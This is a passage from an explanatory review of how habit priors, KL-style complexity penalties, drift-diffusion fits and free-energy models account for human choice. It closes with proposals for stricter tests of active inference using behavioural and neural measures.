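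In the best model, people could also reduce the influence of habit when it conflicted with reward. Across the group, this model's advantage over the simple habit model was small compared with the statistical uncertainty. But the evidence favoured the more flexible model by more than three to one for 30 people, and it favoured the simple one for only seven. A fixed prior with a fixed complexity weight can't produce this reduction in habit's influence. In the free-energy model, these people would have to lower the weight when they noticed a conflict.

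Wagner and colleagues also fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as the accumulation of evidence until it reaches a boundary. When habit and reward agreed, the accumulation started closer to the boundary for the better option. A prior should have this effect, because it favours an option before any evidence about the current trial arrives.

These fits support a habit prior in general more than the KL penalty in particular. A KL penalty would use the logarithm of the habitual odds instead of the difference in frequency. If a person's habitual frequencies for two keys change from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.99 and 0.01, the difference grows only from 0.80 to 0.98, but the log-odds grow from 2.2 to 4.6. Fitting both versions to people with very strong habits could show which describes them better. Wagner and colleagues also present their habit models as combinations of two controllers,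 so the good fit doesn't favour the free-energy model over a two-system one.

### From choices to mechanisms

The studies of repetition and policy complexity show that people often act as if departing from a default carried a penalty. They are much weaker evidence that the brain minimises free energy over an intention variable. The first reason is that different combinations of habit and motivation can produce the same choices. In the Stroop example, a person with a habitual probability of 0.05 for naming the colour, and a goal that favours it by 20 to 1, names it 51% of the time. A person with a habitual probability of 0.35, and a goal that favours it by only about 2 to 1, also names it 51% of the time. By Parr and colleagues' definition, the first person makes an effort of 0.87 and the second only 0.06.

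Researchers can separate the effects of habit and goals by measuring habit when no goal opposes it, or by varying the reward. They would then know how strongly each influences choice, but not how the brain combines them. The same choice probabilities could arise if the brain added a habitual bias to learned values, ran two competing systems or minimised a free energy. Mangalam's objection that modellers often fit the priors after seeing the data also applies here, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for active inference.

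A stricter test would estimate a person's habits from one task and use them, without adjustment, to predict errors, reaction times and effort in another. Evidence for the intention variable itself would require measurements of brain activity. Under Han and colleagues' model, a compact pattern of activity should predict both the animal's next movement and what it will see. Habit and a new goal should both act through this pattern, and with practice the pattern should vary less when no goal is present. So far, Han and colleagues have compared only the general behaviour of their simulated robots with that of animals, and have not fitted the model to the choices of any individual animal or person.
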